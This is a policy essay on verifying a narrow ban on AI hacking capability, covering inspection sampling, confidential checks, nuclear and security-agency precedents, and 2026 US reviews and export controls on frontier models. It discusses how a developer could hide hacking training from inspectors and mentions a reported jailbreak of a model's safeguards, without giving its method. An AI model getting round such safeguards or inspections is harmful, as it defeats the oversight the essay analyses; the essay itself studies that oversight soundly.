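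*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains that a limit on how much computing power anyone may own is relatively simple to verify. Owners declare their chips and the inspector searches for undeclared ones, without needing to know what the chips are doing. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP a second can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so they could not have trained a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in that time.

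An inspector verifying a ban on hacking skill has no such shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses 1% of that, or 10^24, on hacking exercises. At the site with 10,000 chips, the exercises would take about three of the 290 days. From outside, those three days would look much like training the model to repair software.

If 20 frontier runs take place in a year and only one includes hacking exercises, an inspector who examines ten at random has a 50% chance of finding that run. To be confident of finding it, the inspector must examine all 20.

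Within each run, the inspector can work from a sample. If each item in the record represents the same amount of computation and 1% of them are hacking exercises, the chance of finding at least one in n random items is

1 − 0.99^n

A sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. The inspector would read only a small part of the record, but the developer would have to make all of it available, since any item might be in the sample.

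The inspector must also distinguish hacking exercises from ordinary debugging, which may look very similar. Suppose 30% of the items in a legal run are coding tasks, and the inspector mistakes 1% of those for hacking. A sample of 300 items would include about 90 coding tasks, so about 60% of legal runs would raise at least one false alarm. The inspector would then have to question most developers about ordinary coding tasks.

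Baker and colleagues limit their methods to large-scale computing. An inspector could use them to check a rule that covers 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computation. A ban on training on hacking exercises would have to cover all of the data.

The developer could also leave hacking exercises out of the declared run and train the model on them afterward at another site. A site with 1,000 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in about a month and would draw only about 1 megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The inspector would therefore have to track the weights after the declared run. Shavit's system does not cover small fine-tuning runs or copies of the weights.

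Size limits are also easier to enforce automatically than narrow bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand an inspection of any site in another at short notice, but no country has ever done so. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes an AI inspectorate for which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection, without a government having to make an accusation. This trigger could catch a large secret training run, but three days of hacking exercises within an ordinary run would probably not look unusual.

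An inspector could see all the training data and still not know whether a model has a banned skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still write exploits after Moonshot cut the security tasks from its later training. Verifying a ban on the skill itself therefore also requires testing the finished model.

A custodian could make the ban easier to check by making it broader. To stop models from automating AI research, Scher suggests capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors can measure the amount of code more easily than they can judge what a model learns from it. But the cap would restrict developers who only want to build a good programming assistant.

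### What a failed test proves

A capability test is most informative when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a test network, it has some hacking ability, but if it fails, the cause may just be poor instructions, too little time or testers who lacked the right tools. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so test results can justify further investigation but cannot prove that a model is safe.

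Too few attempts can also make a dangerous model look harmless. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated corporate network. If its true success rate was 30%, testers who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing it fail every time. Even ten failures in a row would not rule out a success rate of about 25%.

A test that wrongly clears a model can be worse than no test. Software maintainers who believe that the model cannot write exploits may delay urgent repairs, and a custodian may allow a company to publish the weights. A developer also has reason to prefer weak tests if finding a dangerous capability would bring restrictions. The custodian would need to run its own tests with the model's refusals switched off, and it would need permission to fine-tune the model and enough computing power to match a serious attacker.

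### Answering one question without exposing the rest

Inspections on this scale would put every company's training data, methods and weights within the custodian's reach. A thief or a dishonest inspector could then do great damage. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a developer's work without showing it to the inspector:

1. The developer gives the inspector a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them.
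2. The developer later sends the file to a neutral data centre, which both sides have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the file matches the commitment and run the inspector's tests, which can also stay secret.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The result could be a single yes or no. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement in which the developer submits random samples of its records, and the secure system releases only what the two sides agreed on beforehand.

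Confidential checks by software would suit a narrow mandate well. The staff of a custodian of hacking could learn whether a training run included forbidden exercises without learning how the company trains its models or how capable they are in chemistry. But the software would still have to examine records from every run, so confidentiality wouldn't reduce the number of companies that must submit to inspection.

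The answer also depends on how accurate the test is. If the software misclassifies a debugging task as a hacking exercise, the developer may have to reveal more to show that it hasn't broken the ban. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector could respond to an unclear result by first asking for clarification. Later steps include releasing more detailed results, letting people read the developer's code and, in extreme cases, demanding that the developer switch off some or all of its computers. They also caution that many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

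### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and denatured fuel

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when they wanted to allow civilian atomic energy without spreading the bomb. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a plan for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that peaceful and military atomic work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

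The consultants began by studying inspection and concluded unanimously that it would fail on its own. They argued that inspectors would need to know as much as the people running the plants, because nobody can look for a device they have never heard of. But few talented scientists would want a job that was mostly policing other people's work. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. The consultants gave most weight to rivalry between countries. As long as each country could build its own dangerous plants, it would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

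Their solution was to give an international Atomic Development Authority exclusive control of the dangerous activities: mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and doing research on atomic explosives. This would also make inspection much simpler. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to trace the ore, but if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a ["red light"](S17), whatever its owner intended.

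The same reasoning applies to AI. If only the custodian could train frontier models, any other large training run would be illegal, and the inspector would not need to see its data. Under a narrow ban, the inspector would need to see that data. Because checking for one skill is difficult, a custodian has a practical reason to ask for a wider monopoly, even if it has no interest in the other skills.

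In their chapter on "safe" and "dangerous" activities, the consultants warned that a complete monopoly by the Authority would be hard to live under and might lose public support. They wanted countries and companies to be free to use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors, and to be allowed to run power reactors on "denatured" fuel with some supervision.

Denaturing meant adding another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) that made uranium or plutonium much less useful in a bomb but left it usable as fuel. Chemical methods could not separate the two isotopes. The plan was for the Authority to own the fuel, lease it in denatured form and license the reactors, which would need only light inspection.

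Even if denaturing had worked, the Authority would have controlled about half of all atomic power. The safe reactors would have consumed fuel that only dangerous reactors could make, and the dangerous reactors would have produced about as much power while making it as the safe ones did. Filtered AI models are better in this respect, since a developer can build one without first building a dangerous version. The consultants also expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, and wanted the Authority to do its own research to know when to extend its control.

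On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after the report became public, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the report's five consultants. They wrote that denaturing nuclear fuel would sometimes make a weapon less effective without preventing it. A country that wanted to reverse denaturing would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and treat enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had such a plant, it might need only months. The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but only as part of a wider system of control.

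The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal based on the report, so no international authority ever tested the plan. Reactor-grade plutonium contains more of the isotope that was supposed to make plutonium safe than weapons-grade plutonium does, yet the United States successfully tested a bomb made with it in 1962. The government kept the test secret until 1977. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium*, notes that experts still disagree about what the test proved, partly because the government released so few details. The teaching slides *Nuclear Policy 101* (2025) list nuclear power plants as "not so safe" on second thought.

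The idea worked better for uranium. Most power reactors today use low-enriched uranium, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. Enrichment is difficult and takes specialised equipment, which inspectors can monitor. A filtered AI model is safe only to the extent that its missing knowledge is hard to restore, and restoring it by fine-tuning takes far less equipment than enriching uranium.

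Inspection has also worked better than the consultants expected. Countries kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, and after 1970 most of them accepted international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. The system has had serious failures, including Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Nuclear inspectors can measure and count the material they monitor, and AI inspectors could do the same with chips but not with a model's hacking skill.

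### Whether seeing every model means controlling every model

Premise 4 holds for a ban on hacking skill. The inspector would need access to the data, tasks and results of every frontier run, but that access does not by itself give the custodian a say in what companies build. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and private companies and public utilities still run the plants. But the commission also licenses those plants and can order them to shut down, and the inspectors' power depends largely on what the commission can do with their findings.

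The tools can also turn inspection into control. A network monitor only records activity, but a chip that blocks unapproved work gives whoever sets its rules a veto over all training. The power to switch off a developer's computers during an investigation has a similar effect, especially if false alarms are common. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through such tools.

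A system built to detect one skill may also be able to detect others. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* distinguishes tools that can check several rules from tools that work for only one claim. A custodian with full access to training data could search it for political material as easily as for hacking exercises. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these mechanisms to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Single-purpose tools with yes-or-no answers would make such misuse harder, though the custodian would have to replace them whenever the ban changed.

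A legislature could separate inspection from control by letting the custodian see every run but requiring it to ask a court before stopping one. The custodian could not use its access to decide which harmless models companies may build. Going to court would delay enforcement, which could be serious if a developer copied the weights to another site before the court ruled.

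## How security agencies' narrow mandates have grown

A legislature can confine a custodian to one capability and make it go to court before stopping a training run, but those limits can weaken later. Security agencies' mandates have grown through four mechanisms:

- Officials stretch an elastic definition. If the law says "offensive cyber capability" without defining it, a custodian can decide that any model good at debugging has one.
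- Investigators reuse a power for other ends. Police might ask a custodian that already holds training records to search them for evidence of unrelated crimes.
- Legislators add duties after a crisis, often to an existing agency because that is quicker than creating a new one.
- Secrecy weakens correction, because nobody can object to a use of power they don't know about.

### Delayed-notice search warrants

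Police who search a home under a warrant normally have to tell the occupant. A delayed-notice warrant lets officers search the home secretly, take photographs and tell the occupant weeks or months later. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explicitly allowed federal judges to issue these warrants.

In July 2003 the House of Representatives voted to bar funding for delayed-notice search warrants, which let investigators search a property and notify the owner later. In reply, the Department of Justice (2003) called the warrants vital to its strategy of "detecting and incapacitating terrorists before they are able to strike", and said that investigators had used them only 47 times by April 2003. The Department of Justice (2005) later counted 155 uses by the end of January 2005.

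When Congress renewed other parts of the Act, it ordered the courts to report every year on how often investigators requested these warrants and for which crimes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions* covers 2007, the first full year. Later figures come from the same office's reports for 2013 and 2016 and its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*. The 2020 count of terrorism cases comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021).

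| Fiscal year | Warrants requested | Share for drug offences | Terrorism cases | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 72% | 6 | 0 |
| 2013 | 6,480 | 80% | 39 | 9 |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 77% | 66 | 18 |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 71% | Fewer than 250 | 16 |

Terrorism accounted for at most about 1.4% of requests for delayed-notice search warrants in any of these years. By 2023 the total had fallen to 16,987, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, but drug cases still made up 72%.

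The Patriot Act's provision for secret searches covered every federal crime from the start, so its use outside terrorism cases was not a later expansion. Jerrold Nadler, whose congressional district included the site of the World Trade Center, asked in 2001 what secret searches in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism. Judges had already approved such searches in drug cases in the 1980s. The Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) described the warrants as a decades-old tool that was particularly useful against drug conspiracies. Congress had granted a broad power, though its defenders often promoted it as a counterterrorism measure. Legislators who want a narrow mandate over dangerous AI capabilities should check what a bill's text permits, whatever dangers its sponsors mention.

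The rise in numbers may also overstate the growth in secret searches of homes. Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, points out that the courts' reports combine those searches with phone tracking, GPS tracking and searches of email. One federal judge estimated in 2011 that federal courts approved 20,000 to 30,000 phone-tracking requests a year, and investigators could often get approval without a search warrant. As more judges began to insist on warrants, previously uncounted tracking started to appear in the reports, which may explain part of the increase.

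### The committee on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. President Ford created it in May 1975 through *Executive Order 11858*, when oil-exporting countries were buying large amounts of American assets. According to a Treasury memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service (2018), its aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". For more than a decade the committee monitored investment but had no enforcement power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

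Congress then passed the three laws listed in *CFIUS Laws and Guidance*:

- In 1988, amid concern about Japanese purchases of defence-related companies, it let the president block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.
- In 2007, after a dispute over a Dubai company's plan to take over operations at six American ports, it gave the committee formal authority in statute.
- In 2018, amid concern about Chinese investment, it extended reviews to some investments that give the foreign buyer no control, if the American company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also added some property deals near military sites.

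The committee's mandate also grew because the law does not define national security, so the committee could apply the term to new subjects. It was created in 1975 in response to foreign investment of oil money. In 2019, before the main rules under the 2018 law took effect, it objected to a Chinese company's ownership of the dating app Grindr. Jackson (2020), in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, reports that the concern was foreign access to Americans' personal data, and that the company sold the app.

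Even after the committee's powers widened, filings fell from a peak of about 440 in 2022 to 325 in 2024, then rose to 347 in 2025, according to *National Security* (2026), a post on a blog for deal lawyers. The number of filings depends on how many deals companies make, so the fall does not mean that the committee's mandate shrank.

Most of this growth was deliberate. Legislators debated each law and had reasons to think the dangers had changed. Agencies can also drift, widening their own work without new authority. Stricter wording in the original law can limit drift, but it cannot stop a later legislature from changing the law. Companies that accept a custodian because its mandate is narrow therefore have no guarantee that it will stay narrow.

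### Phone records and secret interpretation

American surveillance law is a clearer example of drift. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court agreed that this could cover records of almost all Americans' phone calls, because the National Security Agency said it needed the whole collection to find connections between suspects. The mandate grew because officials stretched the meaning of "relevant" and secrecy hid what they had done.

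Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, while the public still did not know how the court interpreted it. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it the following month, nine years after the surveillance court first approved it.

The mandate of an AI custodian could grow in the same way. If a law gave the custodian access to training records "relevant" to hacking, it could argue that it needed every company's complete records, since any coding task might improve a model's hacking ability. Premise 4 of the collapse argument would make that claim more plausible than the agency's claim about phone calls.

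### Agencies that avoid new tasks

Some theories of bureaucracy assume that officials normally want their agencies to grow. The economist William Niskanen, for example, argued in 1971 that officials try to maximise their budgets. The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed in *Bureaucracy* (1989), a study of American agencies. He argued that agencies care most about autonomy, the freedom to do their main work without rivals or interference, and so often avoid tasks that differ from that work or would make them new enemies. As the reviewer davekasten notes, Wilson rejected the assumption that all agencies consistently try to maximise the same thing.

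Wilson gives the example of the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents. The Reagan administration gave the bureau a share of that work in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death. An agency that doesn't want a larger mandate can delay getting one, but elected leaders can overrule it.

Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a critical review of Wilson's book, argues that such evidence complements general economic theories of bureaucracy but does not replace them. That seems fair, because a theory about the average agency can be right even if some agencies refuse new work. But a legislature setting up one custodian needs to know how that particular custodian is likely to behave.

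If Wilson is right, a custodian of AI hacking capabilities would probably avoid responsibility for persuasion, which requires different experts and would involve it in political disputes. But it might well seek more control over general coding models, because they are close to its main work and a company that trains one without supervision could undermine that work.

In an earlier essay, summarised in the University of Vermont's *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975)*, Wilson also argued that a major change to an agency has to overcome the same obstacles as the original law, plus opposition from the agency and the groups it serves. This protects an agency from abolition, but it can also make expansion difficult when those groups oppose it.

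### A security programme that stayed narrow

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, required certain chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. They applied only to sites that held set amounts of chemicals, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024). The law exempted water treatment plants and nuclear sites, and Congress never removed those exemptions. According to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, the programme covered about 3,300 high-risk facilities in 2023, and chemical manufacturers wanted to keep it.

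The authority for CFATS expired anyway on 28 July 2023, the date Congress had set. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection blocked the bill in the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports. CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* says that CISA can no longer inspect companies, make them report their chemicals or enforce their security plans. A voluntary scheme continued, but an official quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* said that it was "in no way a replacement".

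The programme shows that a security mandate can stay narrow for 16 years. It is weaker evidence for Wilson's theory, because its limits came from Congress, not from officials refusing more work.

A few cases can't show how often mandates grow, because scholars and journalists write about agencies that expand and mostly ignore those that don't. Suppose 20 of 100 narrow mandates grow, and researchers study 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80. Then 75% of the cases studied would show growth, although only 20% of all the mandates grew. CFIUS and the PATRIOT Act are famous partly because they grew. A fair test would compare the original scope of every security mandate a legislature passed in a given period with its scope 20 years later. Without such a test, the cases show that the four mechanisms are real but not that growth is inevitable.

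### Restraints on a custodian with classified evidence

A custodian may need to keep its tests secret so that attackers can't learn from them and developers can't train models to pass them. The American review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, for example, uses a classified threshold. Secrecy weakens some restraints on the custodian more than others.

Published reporting depends most on how much the government discloses. The warrant reports showed the public how often investigators requested delayed notice and for which crimes, but not what kind of search each warrant allowed, and they did little to limit the power to delay notice. In 2009 the Senate Judiciary Committee cited the small number of terrorism cases when it voted to cut the standard delay in telling occupants about a search from 30 days to seven, but according to Witmer-Rich, the change never became law. CFIUS publishes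 less. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that Congress receives a report each year and the public later gets an unclassified version with the companies' names removed.

The courts' yearly report on secret surveillance must also pass a declassification review by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence before it goes to congressional committees, under the U.S. Code's *Annual reports* section. A custodian could still publish how many models it had examined, how many it had restricted and which listed capability it had cited each time. Readers could then see whether its mandate was widening without learning how to pass a test, provided the categories were narrow enough to avoid the mixing that spoiled the warrant figures.

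A separate budget limits how much work an agency can do more than it limits the agency's legal powers. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes a fall in several measures of the committee's risk-reduction work partly to lapses in government funding, which left its legal powers unchanged. Legislators can also forbid spending on one use of a power, as the House tried and failed to do with delayed-notice warrants in 2003. A small budget might even encourage a custodian to choose a crude rule, such as licensing every large model, because careful testing costs more.

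Courts rarely refused requests for the warrants. Witmer-Rich counts 39 refusals among 14,216 requests from 2006 to 2012, or less than 0.3%. The low rate may reflect prosecutors bringing only strong requests, but the judges also heard from only one side. The secret court approved the phone records programme for years, and an open court ruled against it after the leak allowed opponents to sue.

An AI company would be better placed than a suspect who does not know about a search, because it would know that the custodian had restricted its model. A CFIUS case suggests the limits of this advantage. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a naval training site. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling did not require the government to share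 classified evidence, and the law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision itself. If most of a custodian's evidence were classified, a company with the same rights would see little evidence it could respond to. The legislature would need to let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence and argue against the custodian, and let judges overturn the custodian's decisions.

A closed list of capabilities can restrain a custodian even when the custodian's evidence is secret. If the law names only biological design and hacking, a company can refuse a demand about persuasion without seeing any test results. The American list of dangerous pathogens has likewise kept controls on possession narrow, although the government dropped a separate list from its research rules in 2026. For a list to restrain the custodian, the legislature must define each capability publicly and in enough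 detail to exclude ordinary work. Otherwise, officials could lower a classified threshold to cover more models without changing the published list.

Expiry dates have the strongest record of ending a power. They let opponents end it by blocking renewal, without needing the votes to pass a new law. Section 215 and the chemical programme both had expiry dates. Delayed-notice warrants did not, and the Department of Justice explained in 2003 that Congress reserved expiry dates for powers it considered new. Senator Russell Feingold tried and failed to add one in 2003 and 2005.

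An expiry date limits a custodian even if legislators can't see its classified evidence, because the power ends unless they renew it. But the renewals of section 215 show that legislators may extend a power without understanding how officials use it. The legislature could reduce that risk by requiring an independent inspector with full access to report publicly, before each vote, on whether the custodian had stayed within its list.

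The chemical programme also shows the danger of letting a whole mandate lapse at once. A custodian might be holding the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and those weights would still need guarding after the mandate lapsed. The law could let the custodian's powers over companies expire while making permanent its duty to secure what it already holds.

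## The United States' cyber-based review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government set out to review frontier models for one dangerous capability, hacking. This is the closest real-world test so far of a narrow mandate. Within four weeks, officials had forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay three.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up this process:

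1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models cross it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies.
4. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
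5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can protect important infrastructure.

Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, the White House adviser David Sacks had the order reject licensing because he feared regulatory capture, in which the biggest laboratories shape the rules to their own advantage.

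Only hacking ability can make a model "covered" under the order, but the designation applies to the whole model. The order also leaves the definition of "advanced cyber capabilities" to the classified test, so officials could cover more models by lowering a threshold that the public cannot see.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports described it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so a company and the government could agree never to release it more widely. The article adds that the order relies on no statute, so the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory through the order alone.

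Much of the rest of the order is about protecting possible targets of cyberattacks. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. If this work succeeds, the government has less reason to restrict models for long.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

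On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

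Officials gave two reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that the administration acted after another company reported a jailbreak. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

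The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence agency could use a jailbreak too, but only the second explains the timing. It's less clear what the government had told Anthropic beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, which is hard to reconcile with a request to pause.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

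### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period a new regulation would need.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

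Lawyers raised several objections:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce took the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that it lacked this power.
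- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreign persons from every country.

Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers amounts to access to the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use the answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. With enough effort, a programmer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should be treated differently.

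Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The legal case against the letter looks strong, though Lawfare considered the framework behind it at least plausible on its face.

### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

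Anthropic had by then trained a classifier to block the reported jailbreak, and government researchers had tested it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

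### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting all three to a small group of partners at the government's request. It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

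OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The government therefore had a say in who could use the models and when.

Sol did not reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability under OpenAI's standard. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, it found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But on one benchmark of exploit writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. The NSA's test did not yet exist, so nobody could say whether Sol would have counted as a covered frontier model.

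The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official objected to that description, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The models went on general release on 9 July.

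### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

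On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, describes the framework as covering only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Presidential advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, run the framework's voluntary tests on open-weight models. The White House had put no single department or official in charge of the work, and people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

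The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered. Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests officials could keep the tests classified but publish a separate screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them.

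### Commitments that go beyond hacking

The order's criterion is hacking ability, but companies have since made broader promises. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier "in areas relevant to national security". That phrase could easily include biological design and perhaps automated AI research. The promise also covers future models, while the June letter named only two.

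In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Duball describes the commitment in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls, under which the industry would continue to regulate itself. These safety measures apply to more than hacking. But a pledge by companies cannot amend the June order, so the commitment did not change the definition of a covered frontier model.

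### Licensing, cooperation or missing law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together work as a licensing system, though no single step does. He says they let the president set the standards for new frontier models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public may use them. He warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

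Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* says the June letter amounted to the compulsory approval system that the order had disclaimed, and argues that the government applied this system selectively to a company it disliked.

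The administration replies that companies take part by choice. The text of the order supports this, and OpenAI described its delay as voluntary. But HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary a review can be after the government has imposed export controls on one company's latest model. OpenAI had watched a rival refuse to pause a release and then lose the right to sell its best models abroad, so it had good reason to agree to the next request even if the order allowed it to refuse.

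Conner's description fits what happened in June and July. The evidence that it applies to every leading model is weaker, consisting mainly of one order and one request within two weeks. The voluntary framework has been in place since August, but its secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a company could safely decline to take part.

Others put more of the blame on the lack of a suitable law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that, without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no option but to send private orders to individual companies. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through clear and fair procedures. Conner also thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily, as long as they must disclose their actions and courts can review them. He acknowledges that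 the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

These readings are compatible. Officials who face a possible emergency without a law designed for it will use whatever powers they have, and the result can work like licensing even if nobody planned it. A better law would make the process fairer and easier to challenge, but it would not by itself make hacking ability easier to separate from the rest of a model.

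### What followed from inseparable capabilities

The concern about Fable 5 was that users could get round its safeguards against hacking, but the controls cut off access to the entire model, even for customers who used it only to review contracts. Some of this was hard to avoid, because the hacking ability was in the same weights as the model's other abilities. If officials no longer trusted the safeguards, they had no quick way to withdraw the hacking ability alone.

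But the lasting fix was limited to one classifier. Once Anthropic improved it, the rest of the model became available again. Inseparability therefore explains the loss of the whole model while the company fixed the classifier, but not a permanent system for approving everything a model does.

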